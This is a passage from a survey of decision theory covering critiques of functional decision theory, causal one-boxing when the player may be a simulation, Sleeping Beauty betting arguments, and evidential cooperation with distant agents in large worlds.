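| Owners who would refuse | 100 | 100, all to damaged houses | $100,000 |

Her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites, so FDT also recommends refusing to pay. People who pay more often get a letter that implies they have no termites, but their policy costs them $900 each on average.

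Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the tickle defence can't help here. Even if the homeowner knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly, she can still infer from the letter and her choice whether she has termites. An evidentialist can reply, as Ahmed did about the bets on baseball, that we should compare people with the same evidence. Among owners who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse.

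The reply is consistent, but an evidentialist choosing a policy the day before, with no letter yet, would commit to refusing. *V* is −$100,000 for a binding commitment to refuse and −$100,900 for one to pay. XOR blackmail is therefore a good argument for choosing policies before the evidence comes in. It is a weaker argument for FDT in particular, because the evidentialist can reach this policy without assuming anything about what her decision procedure is or who else runs it.

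### Spohn's causal argument for one box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion" (2012) that causal decision theorists should one-box. He keeps causal decision theory, but he thinks its proponents have applied it to too simple a model, one that includes the effects of the agent's act but omits its causes.

Spohn therefore adds a reflexive model, in which the agent also represents how her decision situation (her beliefs, desires and intentions) causes what she does. In Newcomb's problem, that situation causes both her act and the prediction. If she evaluates it along with the act, she compares a state of mind that leads to one-boxing and a full opaque box with one that leads to two-boxing and an empty opaque box. The link between what she evaluates and the million is then an ordinary causal one. Spohn uses the same method to defend drinking Kavka's toxin.

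Spohn's argument needs no claims about abstract computations, which is an advantage over FDT. But a two-boxer will ask when the decision situation formed. If it formed before the predictor looked, Spohn's advice is close to the early commitment that CDT already endorses. If she is still deliberating afterwards, she will say that the states the predictor examined are in the past and that her present intentions can't change them. Spohn has to explain why she may still treat those states as open.

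### Good procedures and rational acts

Schwarz refereed the paper on FDT for a journal and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* in 2018. He thinks the rational choice with two full transparent boxes is to take both, because the player is then guaranteed $1,000 more. He grants that nearly everyone who leaves the $1,000 behind ends up with a million. But he disputes the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from this, that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent to have it.

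William MacAskill argued against functional decision theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case known as Bomb. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, which will kill her if she takes that box. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb there because he predicted that she would take the right one, and he errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* adds that she is the last person in the universe and that nobody will ever predict her actions again.

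FDT recommends the left box, even though she can see the bomb in it and will burn to death if she takes it. If her decision procedure yields "left", there is almost certainly no bomb and she saves $100. If it yields "right", she almost certainly pays the $100. The left box therefore comes out better unless dying is worse for her than losing about 10²⁶ dollars.

Some defenders answer that almost nobody with this procedure would ever see the bomb, and that we shouldn't judge a theory by such an improbable case, just as we shouldn't call a lottery ticket a good purchase because one buyer won. But that buyer didn't know she would win when she bought the ticket, whereas the agent knows about the bomb before she chooses. The comparison works only if we already agree that she should disregard what she sees.

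*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* interprets these theories as being about which commitments an agent should make. Causal theorists would have little to object to if the agent makes those commitments before the prediction. But the theories then lose the advantage their inventors claimed, that the agent doesn't need to have committed in advance.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the complaint in general terms in the LessWrong post *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. On this view, a decision theory should be about which decisions are wise, but FDT is instead about which dispositions are desirable or how one should program an AI. A commenter called this tendentious, a way of winning by definition. The commenter has a point, since Yudkowsky and Soares do intend FDT as a theory of which acts are rational. Even so, they need to give critics a reason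 to think that the best procedure always produces rational acts, and Bomb is hard to dismiss by appealing to how well the procedure does on average.

FDT's defenders also claim that its followers do at least as well as anyone else in fair problems, those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes a case that Schwarz devised against this claim. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT with the same father would notice that he already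 exists, so he would not have children and would be content.

Heighn, who defends FDT, replies that the comparison is unfair because the father always follows FDT, whichever theory the son follows. If each father had followed his son's theory, the causal theorist's father would also have stayed childless, and the causal theorist would never have existed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a simpler case, in which someone punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent does. They consider this unfair to FDT but admit that they have no precise definition of a fair problem, which makes it hard to test the claim that FDT wins every fair problem.

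### When two systems run the same procedure

Whether the agent takes one box under FDT depends on whether the predictor's reasoning counts as a version of hers. MacAskill's second main objection is that there is no exact fact about this. Two calculators of the same make clearly run the same procedure. It is less clear whether a predictor with only a rough psychological model of the agent runs her procedure, or whether another person does if they reason in much the same way but weigh one consideration differently.

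Neal's predictor guesses from people's height, birthplace and education and is right 77% of the time, so EDT recommends taking one box. But he doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so the correlation seems to resemble the one in the smoking lesion case, and FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. If he refined his method until it amounted to a simulation of each player, FDT would have to switch to one box at some point, even though his accuracy might hardly have changed.

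Defenders could say that the dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they write that an imperfect model weakens it without removing it. They would then need a way to measure it, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full statement of FDT requires a theory of "algorithmic similarity". Without such a theory, it is clear what FDT recommends for exact copies, but much less clear what it recommends for two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma. If the strangers reason too differently to count as following one procedure, FDT recommends the same choice as CDT.

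### If a computation had a different output

Even with an exact copy, FDT requires the agent to suppose something that may be impossible. If her procedure is a mathematical function that yields "one box", it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. Asking what would have happened if it had yielded "both boxes" is like asking what would be true if the sum were 3159. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of them as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

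Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage this kind of reasoning anyway. Mathematicians, for example, work out what would follow if a conjecture were false without knowing whether it is. They also say that CDT is in a similar position under determinism, when an agent can perform only one act but has to imagine performing another. The comparison answers the charge that FDT's followers are specially deluded about what they control, but it doesn't supply the missing method. Statisticians know a good deal about how to find a causal graph from experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to find the corresponding graph for logical dependence.

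Although Kocurek is a causal theorist, he thinks in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that counterpossibles are a less serious problem for FDT than both sides assume. He notes that "if my decision procedure yielded two boxes" has two readings. If it refers to the particular function the agent in fact uses, the supposition is impossible. It can also refer to whichever procedure she would be using, which makes it an ordinary supposition, since she could have been using a different one. Kocurek argues that the second reading is enough to give FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. It also suits human beings, who don't know exactly which function describes their reasoning. Only an agent who is certain of her own procedure, as an AI with access to its source code might be, has to reason from an impossible supposition.

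Kocurek considers Schwarz's worry as it applies to such agents. If we suppose a contradiction, "*X* and not *X*", each half seems to have probability 1, but the rules of probability require the two probabilities to add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the agent's "not" may change its meaning within the supposition, while the theorist who states the rules keeps the ordinary "not". The probabilities the theorist writes down can then obey the rules. To judge a counterpossible, the agent considers other ways of interpreting its words that would make the first part true, and asks whether they would also make the rest true. Kocurek doesn't claim that this theory is complete, because it must still specify which of the vastly many interpretations are reasonable.

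*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, grants that FDT leaves important terms undefined. It argues that well-defined theories can do what FDT set out to do, and proposes a variant meant to avoid the undefined terms. It also jokingly disputes Bentham's Bulldog's count of one academic decision theorist who accepts FDT by adding a second.

### Choosing whole policies

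Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects a whole policy, although in their paper the agent mostly selects an act for the observation she has made. They expected the difference to matter only when several agents are involved. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 agents who reason identically and can't communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, each agent who abstained gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. As long as the agents have the same information, they will all volunteer or all abstain, so they should abstain.

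In a variant of this case, each agent has a different number from 1 to 1,000. CDT and EDT still recommend abstaining, and loops believes that FDT does too if it selects acts one at a time, because agents with different numbers then treat their decisions as independent. If FDT selects policies instead, the agents can all adopt a rule such as "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does". Such a rule is worth about $999,000 to each agent before she learns her number.

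There are 1,000 such rules, all equally good, and FDT doesn't specify how to choose among them. Even if all the agents accept FDT, they succeed only if they break the tie in the same way. An agent who already knows that she is number 1 also doesn't want to start following FDT, just as nobody who has seen the coin land tails would want to start paying the mugger.

One commenter doubted that a good theory has to pick a particular agent, since it could have the agents toss coins instead. If these agents had coins, each should volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%. That would be worth about $992,000 to her, roughly $7,000 less than an agreed rule.

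In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learning agent that chooses among policies, rating each by the worst result its hypotheses allow. They report that it makes the best choice in Newcomb's problem, meaning the one with the highest reward in an environment that responds to policies, and that it outperforms agents based on classical decision theories.

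## Choosing when you may be a simulation, 2001–2026

According to FDT, a player should take one box because a good prediction depends on the same procedure as her choice. Some writers think that CDT can recommend one box too, if the predictor works by running a copy of the player. While she deliberates, she can't tell whether she is the real player or the copy. If she is the copy, the predictor hasn't yet filled the box, and her choice will cause him to fill it or leave it empty.

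### How a causal theorist can take one box

In his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson (2005) called the prediction "you-complete". He meant that anyone who could reliably make it could also predict everything else about you, since you might base your choice on any thought. His imaginary player remembers an annoying summer-camp counsellor, counts the letters in a few words connected with him, gets 27 and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, the predictor would have to run through the same memories, and Aaronson thinks such a detailed simulation would be a second copy of the player. She can't prove that she is the original by pinching herself, because the copy would do the same.

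Neal made the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. He points out that the argument also weakens Nozick's story about the friend who can see into the opaque box. If the player is a copy, the friend may not exist, and if he exists and understands the situation, he will advise her to take one box.

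In his 2026 paper, Neal works out what the original receives in each case:

| | She is the original, and the copy took one box | She is the original, and the copy took both | She is the copy, and the original will take one box | She is the copy, and the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

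The player can't influence which column she is in, so these are proper states for CDT. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in the first two columns, but taking one box is better by $1,000,000 in the last two, so neither choice is dominant. If *q* is her credence that she is the copy, then

$$U(\text{one box}) - U(\text{both boxes}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q - 1{,}000\,(1-q)$$

One-boxing is better when 1,000,000*q* exceeds 1,000(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* exceeds 1/1001. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, one-boxing is better by $499,500. It would still be better by $50,000 if the smaller prize were $900,000, the sum for which Nozick thought nearly all one-boxers would take both boxes.

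In the discussion of the forum post *Simulation aware causal decision theory*, one commenter suspects that this amounts to backwards causation. Another answers that the player may be acting before the predictor does, so her choice would influence only what comes later. One of Aaronson's readers proposed taking one box in the simulation so that the real player could take both. The plan fails because the player doesn't know whether she is the simulated player or the real one, so she can't follow a different rule in each case.

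### What the copy has to be like

The argument assumes that the copy is conscious. Neal accepts functionalism, the view that anything that works like a mind in the relevant ways has a mind's experiences. If a simulation had no experiences, a player who knew she was conscious would know she was the original. Her *q* would be zero, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

The copy must also be unable to tell that it is a copy, so the predictor has to simulate the room as well as the player. If the simulated room had a visible flaw, a player who saw no flaw would know she was the original. Quantum physics rules out copying a brain's exact physical state without disturbing it, but the simulation doesn't have to be that exact. A program running on an ordinary computer would be much easier to copy, but Neal is unsure whether two identical runs would create two conscious beings or one, so it is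 unclear what *q* should be.

Finally, the copy has to care about the original's money. It will never spend any itself, and the predictor will probably switch it off once it has chosen. If it cares only about its own future, its choice affects nothing it wants. A player with such desires should therefore decide as if she were the original, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

Neal thinks complete indifference would be bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and the copy is never sure that it isn't the original. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her exact present self would have no reason to care about her own future. This is debatable, since most people do distinguish between their own future and that of someone who resembles them. But a little concern is enough. If the copy values each of the original's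 dollars at *c* times what the original would, the condition at *q* = 1/2 is 1,000,000*c* > 1,000, so *c* only has to exceed 0.001. The copy could also care about something other than the original. If the player had always meant to give the money to charity, for instance, she wouldn't care who collected it.

The argument doesn't lead CDT to recommend cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Suppose Ann can't tell whether she is Ann or Ben. Whichever she is, leaving the $1,000 costs her $1,000 and gives a million to the other player, so if she cares only about her own winnings, she should take the $1,000. In Newcomb's problem with a simulation, by contrast, only the original gets paid, and the original and the simulation both want the original to be rich.

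### Predictors that don't run a copy

Neal's statistical predictor guesses from facts such as height and birthplace, so no copy exists and *q* is zero. CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Its recommendation depends on how the predictor works rather than how often he is right. Suppose another predictor runs a perfect simulation, but his assistant fills the box wrongly 30% of the time. If the player is the copy, taking one box raises the probability of a full box from 0.3 to 0.7, which is worth $400,000 to the original. At *q* = 1/2, one-boxing is better by $199,500. CDT therefore recommends one box against this predictor, who is right 70% of the time, but both boxes against Neal's predictor, who is right 77% of the time.

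Neal argues for taking both boxes when the predictor is a statistician, using an example in which the statistician makes the same prediction for everyone in a town. Players know that either 80% or 20% of the town's people take one box. The predictor fills every opaque box if one-boxers are the majority and none otherwise. A player who considers herself typical will treat her choice as evidence of what the majority does, so *V* is $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both. But because the opaque boxes in a town are either all full or all empty, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours. Neal concludes that one-boxers can't ask these two-boxers why they aren't rich. They still could if there were many such towns, because most one-boxers would then live in towns where the boxes are full.

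Neal also uses the simulation argument against EDT. If nearly perfect prediction requires a simulation, even CDT recommends taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect, so the appeal of taking one box is not evidence for EDT. This argument depends on whether accurate prediction requires a copy of the player. Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor only has to foresee one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. One of them added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether the player had heard of it and accepted it. Aaronson replied that the copy has to exist only at the moment of choice, but must include whatever the choice might depend on. His argument is convincing if the predictor is never wrong, but less so if the predictor is right 99% of the time, since he could misjudge the few people who choose by counting letters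 and still be that accurate.

The threshold of 1/1001 also assumes that a single copy settles the prediction. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and goes with the majority. If the player is sure that the others will all take one box, her choice can't change the majority, and under CDT she should take both in case she is the original. But if they all reason this way, they lose the million. Neal finds that it is stable for her to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983 if she expects the others to do the same. On average, this brings the original eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain comes from letting the copies choose differently, which would be impossible if they counted as one person making one choice.

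The details of the simulation matter even more when both boxes are transparent. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post that compares several simulation schemes, suggests that a follower of EDT can do well without committing in advance if she is unsure whether she is the original or a simulated copy. If the predictor shows the copy two full boxes, a player who sees the million may be the copy, so both theories can tell her to leave the $1,000. If he instead asks the copy beforehand what it would do, a player who sees the million knows she is the original.

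### A bet that depends on how often one wakes

Neal sets *q* at 1/2 because the player has no information about which of the two she is. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such credences, and mostly discuss the question through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday after giving her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails?

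Elga answered that Beauty's credence in tails should be 2/3. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, and if she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. The three possible wakings are therefore equally probable, and two of them follow tails. Lewis replied in 2001 that her credence should stay at 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up whichever way the coin landed. Philosophers call the two sides thirders and halfers, after their credence in heads.

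Suppose that at each waking Beauty can accept a bet that loses $3 if the coin landed heads and gains $1 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she loses $3 on heads and gains $2 on tails, when she wakes twice. Her expected value before the experiment is 0.5 × (−$3) + 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50, so she should plan to refuse.

When she wakes, EDT and CDT give different values to the bet. Beauty is sure that she will choose the same way at both wakings, since nothing distinguishes them. Under EDT, accepting is therefore evidence that she gains $2 on tails. Under CDT she counts only the $1 that her present choice would bring her, because she can't influence the other waking. If she is a thirder,

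$$V(\text{accept}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-3) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = +\tfrac{1}{3}$$

$$U(\text{accept}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-3) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

A thirder who follows EDT accepts a bet that she would have planned to refuse, because she counts the second tails waking twice, once in her credence and once in the payoff. Over 1,000 runs of the experiment, there are about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, and her credence of 2/3 in tails already reflects the extra wakings. She then credits each tails waking with the full $2 won across both wakings. This gives a total of $2,000, but she will win only $1,000.

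A halfer who follows EDT avoids this mistake, since for her *V* is −$0.50, exactly the bet's value in advance. A halfer who follows CDT also refuses this bet, but she makes the opposite mistake with a second one, which gains $3 on heads and loses $2 at each waking on tails:

| | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Value in advance | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Thirder, CDT | −$0.33 | −$0.33 |
| Thirder, EDT | +$0.33 | −$1.67 |
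| Halfer, CDT | −$1.00 | +$0.50 |
| Halfer, EDT | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz compares Beauty's bets to a twin prisoner's dilemma. Two clones may each open a box. If both do, they have an even chance of getting $60 or paying $80, an average loss of $10. If neither does, they lose nothing. Yet each clone's expected payoff is higher if she opens her box, whatever the other does. EDT recommends leaving the boxes closed, just as it recommends cooperating with a twin.

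### Briggs on which credences suit which theory

In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers. The argument uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock had described one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that loses $15 on heads and gains $15 on tails. At each waking, the bookmaker offers her a bet that gains $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet also includes a few cents to tempt her. If she accepts them all, she loses about $5 however the coin lands.

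A halfer who follows CDT accepts each of these bets as fair. Lewis was both a halfer and a causal theorist, so this Dutch book would work against him. But a halfer who follows EDT values the waking bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −$5 and refuses it. A different Dutch book works against thirders who follow EDT. They accept the first bet in the table, and if they also accept a fair bet on Sunday that gains $2.50 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails, they lose $0.50 overall either way. Briggs proved that no Dutch book works against causal thirders or evidential halfers, since both bet as a plan made on Sunday would require.

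The pairing does not settle which credence is right. Someone convinced by Elga's argument for 2/3 has a reason to prefer CDT, while someone convinced by Lewis's argument for 1/2 has a reason to prefer EDT. Schwarz also raises the possibility that the right credence in one variant of the problem depends on whether we use EDT or CDT to assess Beauty's choice of a rule for updating her beliefs.

Halfers must also say what Beauty should think once she learns that it is Monday. Lewis thought her credence in heads should rise to 2/3. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that this exposes her to a Dutch book whichever decision theory she follows. For example, she might accept a bet on Sunday that loses $1.50 on heads and gains $1.50 on tails, then, once she learns that it is Monday, accept another that gains $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. She loses $0.50 either way. Briggs's halfers escape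 because they keep their credence at 1/2 on Monday. However, Conitzer constructs another Dutch book, aimed at halfers who follow EDT, in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017). He suggests that variants of the problem might help decide between CDT and EDT.

Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) supports the causal thirder more directly. He proves that if Beauty's total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each waking, a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest expected payoff, as calculated in advance. Halfers who follow CDT may not, because they give too little weight to wakings that occur alongside many others.

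Newcomb's problem with one simulation has this additive structure, since the copy's choice adds $1,000,000 or nothing to the payoff and the original's adds $1,000 or nothing. Suppose a player thinks the predictor runs a copy with probability *s* and otherwise uses statistics. If she reasons like a thirder, she gives equal weight to everyone she might be, so her probability *q* of being the copy is *s*/(1 + *s*), and under CDT she should take one box if *s* is above 1/1000. If she reasons like a halfer, *q* = *s*/2, and she should take one box only if *s* is above about 1/500. Adopted in advance, a policy of one-boxing would cause an average gain of 1,000,000*s* dollars and cost $1,000, so the thirder's threshold is the better one. On either view, a causal theorist who thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor runs a copy should take one box.

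### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to determine what Beauty should do without settling what she should believe. He notes that a thirder who follows CDT generally acts like a halfer who follows EDT, so neither her credences nor her decision theory can be inferred from her acts. He therefore works out her choice using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, what she values, and the fact that she will choose the same way both times she wakes.

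In his example, Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose that she wants to maximize the total gain across her wakings. If she pays *x* pounds each time, the policy is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,x = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\,x$$

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would if she bet according to her credence. If she instead cares about the average gain per waking, the policy is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and she should pay only up to £1/2, like a halfer.

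If each version of Beauty is selfish, the price she should pay depends on whom she counts as herself. In a variant of the problem, the coin decides whether researchers create one person or two. A selfish person should pay up to £2/3 if she disregards a heads world in which somebody else exists in her place, but only up to £1/2 if she identifies with whoever exists there. The price therefore depends on the agents' concern for one another, as the copy's choice did in Newcomb's problem.

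Armstrong derives some of these prices from the principle that on Sunday Beauty can commit her later selves to a policy they would share. CDT allows this. For selfish agents he needs a stronger principle, under which their choices are linked even though neither influences the other. He admits that a causal theorist could object that this principle assumes evidential reasoning. He replies that even a causal theorist would want future copies of herself to follow it. But she could accept this and still deny that a copy has a reason to follow the principle once it exists.

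Anthropic decision theory extends the idea to agents who are not identical. A linking restricts the combinations of choices that two agents might make, and it is self-confirming if their believing it would make it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, so the belief is false. An agent who follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility assuming the linking holds.

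For example, suppose that each version of Beauty has an even chance of valuing the coupon at five pence extra because she likes its colour. They can still rely on choosing alike when the price is below £2/3 or more than five pence above it. Between those prices they can't, because if both assumed they would choose alike, one might buy and the other refuse. Agents who differ more than this may also disagree about how to divide what they gain by cooperating. Armstrong regards that as a problem of negotiation, which his theory doesn't solve.

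## Acting on correlations with distant agents, 2017–2026

Armstrong's copies gain by treating their choices as linked, and his reasoning doesn't require them to be near one another. If the universe is large enough, someone in a region that no signal from here can reach may face much the same choice as we do. CDT gives us no reason to consider such people when we decide, because we can't affect what they do. EDT gives us one if our choice is evidence about theirs and we care what they do.

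### A copy light-years away

In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system that wants only money for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. The two are so far apart that light from one cannot reach the other before both have chosen.

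These are the prizes in Lewis's prisoner's dilemma. As in that case, EDT and FDT recommend sending the million, while CDT recommends taking the $1,000. If the system is 99% sure that its copy will take the $1,000, sending the million has an expected payoff of only 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 under CDT.

Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong figure. A system that sends the million should expect to receive a million, because its copy is certain to do the same. A causal theorist can agree with this prediction and still treat the copy's choice as fixed when she decides.

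Carlsmith then puts a whiteboard in each room. Whatever the system writes on its board also appears on the other, light-years away, and it would fail to make the two boards differ even if someone offered it ten million dollars. He concludes that the system has a kind of control over the other board without causally influencing it, and he finds this extremely weird.

The same kind of control extends to the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and the two systems choose on Friday. The system's state on Monday, together with its program, already settles what it will do. On Friday it can't change Monday's state, but it can still decide what that state was always going to lead to. A sealed copy kept since Monday and run afterwards would make the same choice. Carlsmith doesn't think this is much more puzzling than deciding the future in a deterministic world, where the future is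 as fixed as the past.

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought "control" was a misleading word for correlation. Another pointed out that if we rule out the outcomes in which the systems choose differently, because the set-up makes them impossible, we should also rule out one of the other two, since the program already determines whether both systems send the million or both take the $1,000. The best reply is that each system knows the choices will match but doesn't yet know what they will be. That is a good reason for it to leave mismatched choices out of its predictions, but a causal theorist will still include them when she compares acts, as she does in any deterministic world.

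In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her. She can't do anything similar with a distant copy that already exists, because a commitment made now won't affect it. She therefore has no indirect way to achieve cooperation with agents she has never been able to affect.

The argument for cooperating doesn't require a perfect copy. Carlsmith considers a version in which the original wants to create flourishing utopias, but the authorities have altered the copy to want paperclips. He thinks the original should still cooperate if their choices are correlated enough and mutual cooperation is valuable enough. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to his essay, adds that the two need to share only a decision algorithm, not a whole mind. Few distant agents are likely to be copies of anyone on Earth, but some may make decisions in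 a similar way to people here.

### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) begins with a variant of Hofstadter's letter. Twenty people who think alike about such problems each choose between C, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and D, which adds $5 to their own. If all of them choose C, each gets $38, and if all choose D, each gets $5. D is dominant, and a person who chooses D while everyone else chooses C gets $43.

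Suppose that a player's answering C rather than D raises the probability that each of the others answers C by *d*. EDT recommends C if 19 × 2 × *d* is more than 5, so *d* must be above about 0.13. With two million other players, *d* would only have to exceed 0.00000125, because the player still gives up $5 but many more people might benefit her.

Oesterheld doesn't think this reasoning matters much among people on Earth, since we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide. We have no such evidence about agents in distant parts of the universe. His argument for cooperating with them goes roughly as follows:

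1. The universe is probably so large that it contains many agents whom we can't affect or observe.
2. Some of them reason about decisions as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
3. Some of these agents have different values from ours.
4. We care about what happens where they are, and they care about what happens here.
5. Each side can sometimes do a lot for the other's values at little cost to its own.
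6. If we help their values when this is cheap, that is evidence that they help ours.
7. Both sides can therefore expect to do better, by their own standards, if they help each other's values.

He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, using "multiverse" for any large enough universe, including one that is just infinite in space. Later writers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

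In Oesterheld's example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and very little suffering is left in her world. She can either reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 by her standards, or create a society of happy people who make art and do science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. One of those agents lives in a world already full of art and interesting events, but also wars, crises and suffering animals. This second agent could relieve much of the suffering without giving up much that she values. If the two reason alike, each agent's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

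Helping someone can be worthwhile even if that person can't help in return. Suppose Ann can benefit only Ben's values, Ben only Cara's, and Cara only Ann's. If Ann's choice is evidence about Cara's, Ann has a reason to help Ben. She doesn't need to check whether Cara has helped, just as she wouldn't need to check on an exact copy of herself.

The argument works only if some agents reason like us but have different values. If everyone who reasoned like us also shared our values, there would be nothing to exchange. We also can't benefit agents who don't care about our part of the universe. Someone who only wants a comfortable life for herself can neither give nor receive anything through ECL.

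### When cooperation pays

Suppose that cooperating sets an agent's own values back by 1 unit and gives the other side *b* units, and that agents on the other side face the same choice. *N*₁ distant agents share her values and *N*₂ have the other side's values. Her cooperation raises the probability that each agent in the first group cooperates by *d*₁, and that each agent in the second does by *d*₂.

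She can then expect *d*₂*N*₂ more acts of cooperation from the other side, each worth *b* by her standards. But she can also expect *d*₁*N*₁ more from agents who share her values, and each of these acts costs her values 1, as her own does. EDT therefore recommends cooperating if

$$d_2 N_2 b > 1 + d_1 N_1$$

The table gives three cases, with a million agents on each side:

| *d*₁ | *d*₂ | *b* | Expected gain | Expected cost | EDT's advice |
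|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 3 | 3,000 | 1,001 | cooperate |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 3 | 300 | 1,001 | don't |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,001 | cooperate |

In all three cases, the agent's own sacrifice of 1 makes almost no difference. The advice depends on how *bd*₂*N*₂ compares with *d*₁*N*₁, so it would be the same in a universe a thousand times larger. When *b* is 3, her choice must be at least about a third as good a sign of what the other side does as of what her own side does. A vast population can make up for weak correlations, but not if they are much weaker between agents with different values than between agents who share the same values.

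Under CDT, the agent's choice affects neither group, so by cooperating she loses 1 and gains nothing. She should cooperate only if she already cares about the other side's values for their own sake. Under FDT, the answer depends on which agents run her procedure. If everyone on both sides does, her choice determines what they all do, and cooperating gains 3,000,000 for her values and loses 1,000,001. If only those who share her values run it, cooperating loses the same amount and gains nothing. FDT lacks an account of when two agents run the same procedure, and this gap therefore matters even more here than for two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma.

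The other side must also be able to expect a gain. Suppose *b* is 3 for both sides and a choice is equally good evidence about everyone. If four million agents share her values and one million don't, cooperating has an expected gain of 3,000 and an expected loss of 4,001, so under EDT her side should not cooperate. Members of the smaller side would gain if the larger side cooperated, but if they can work out that it won't, their own cooperation is no longer evidence that it will. Both sides might still gain from a bargain in which the larger side gives up less, so they need some way of deciding how much each should give.

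### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem among agents who can't communicate. Each of *n* players lives in a separate universe and has a type, made up of her values and her circumstances. She knows her own type *t* and has a credence *P*(*t*′ | *t*) that any given other player has type *t*′. The main results assume that the total value, by her lights, is the sum of what each player contributes. This assumption suits someone who wants to maximize total welfare, but not someone who cares about average welfare.

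If there are many players, she can ignore what she produces in her own universe. A proposed compromise is then better for her than no cooperation if

$$\sum_{t' \neq t} P(t' \mid t) \times \text{gain from type } t' \;>\; P(t \mid t) \times \text{loss from her own type}$$

The losses count because other players of her type would also compromise. If she is certain that everyone is of her type, she can't gain from trade.

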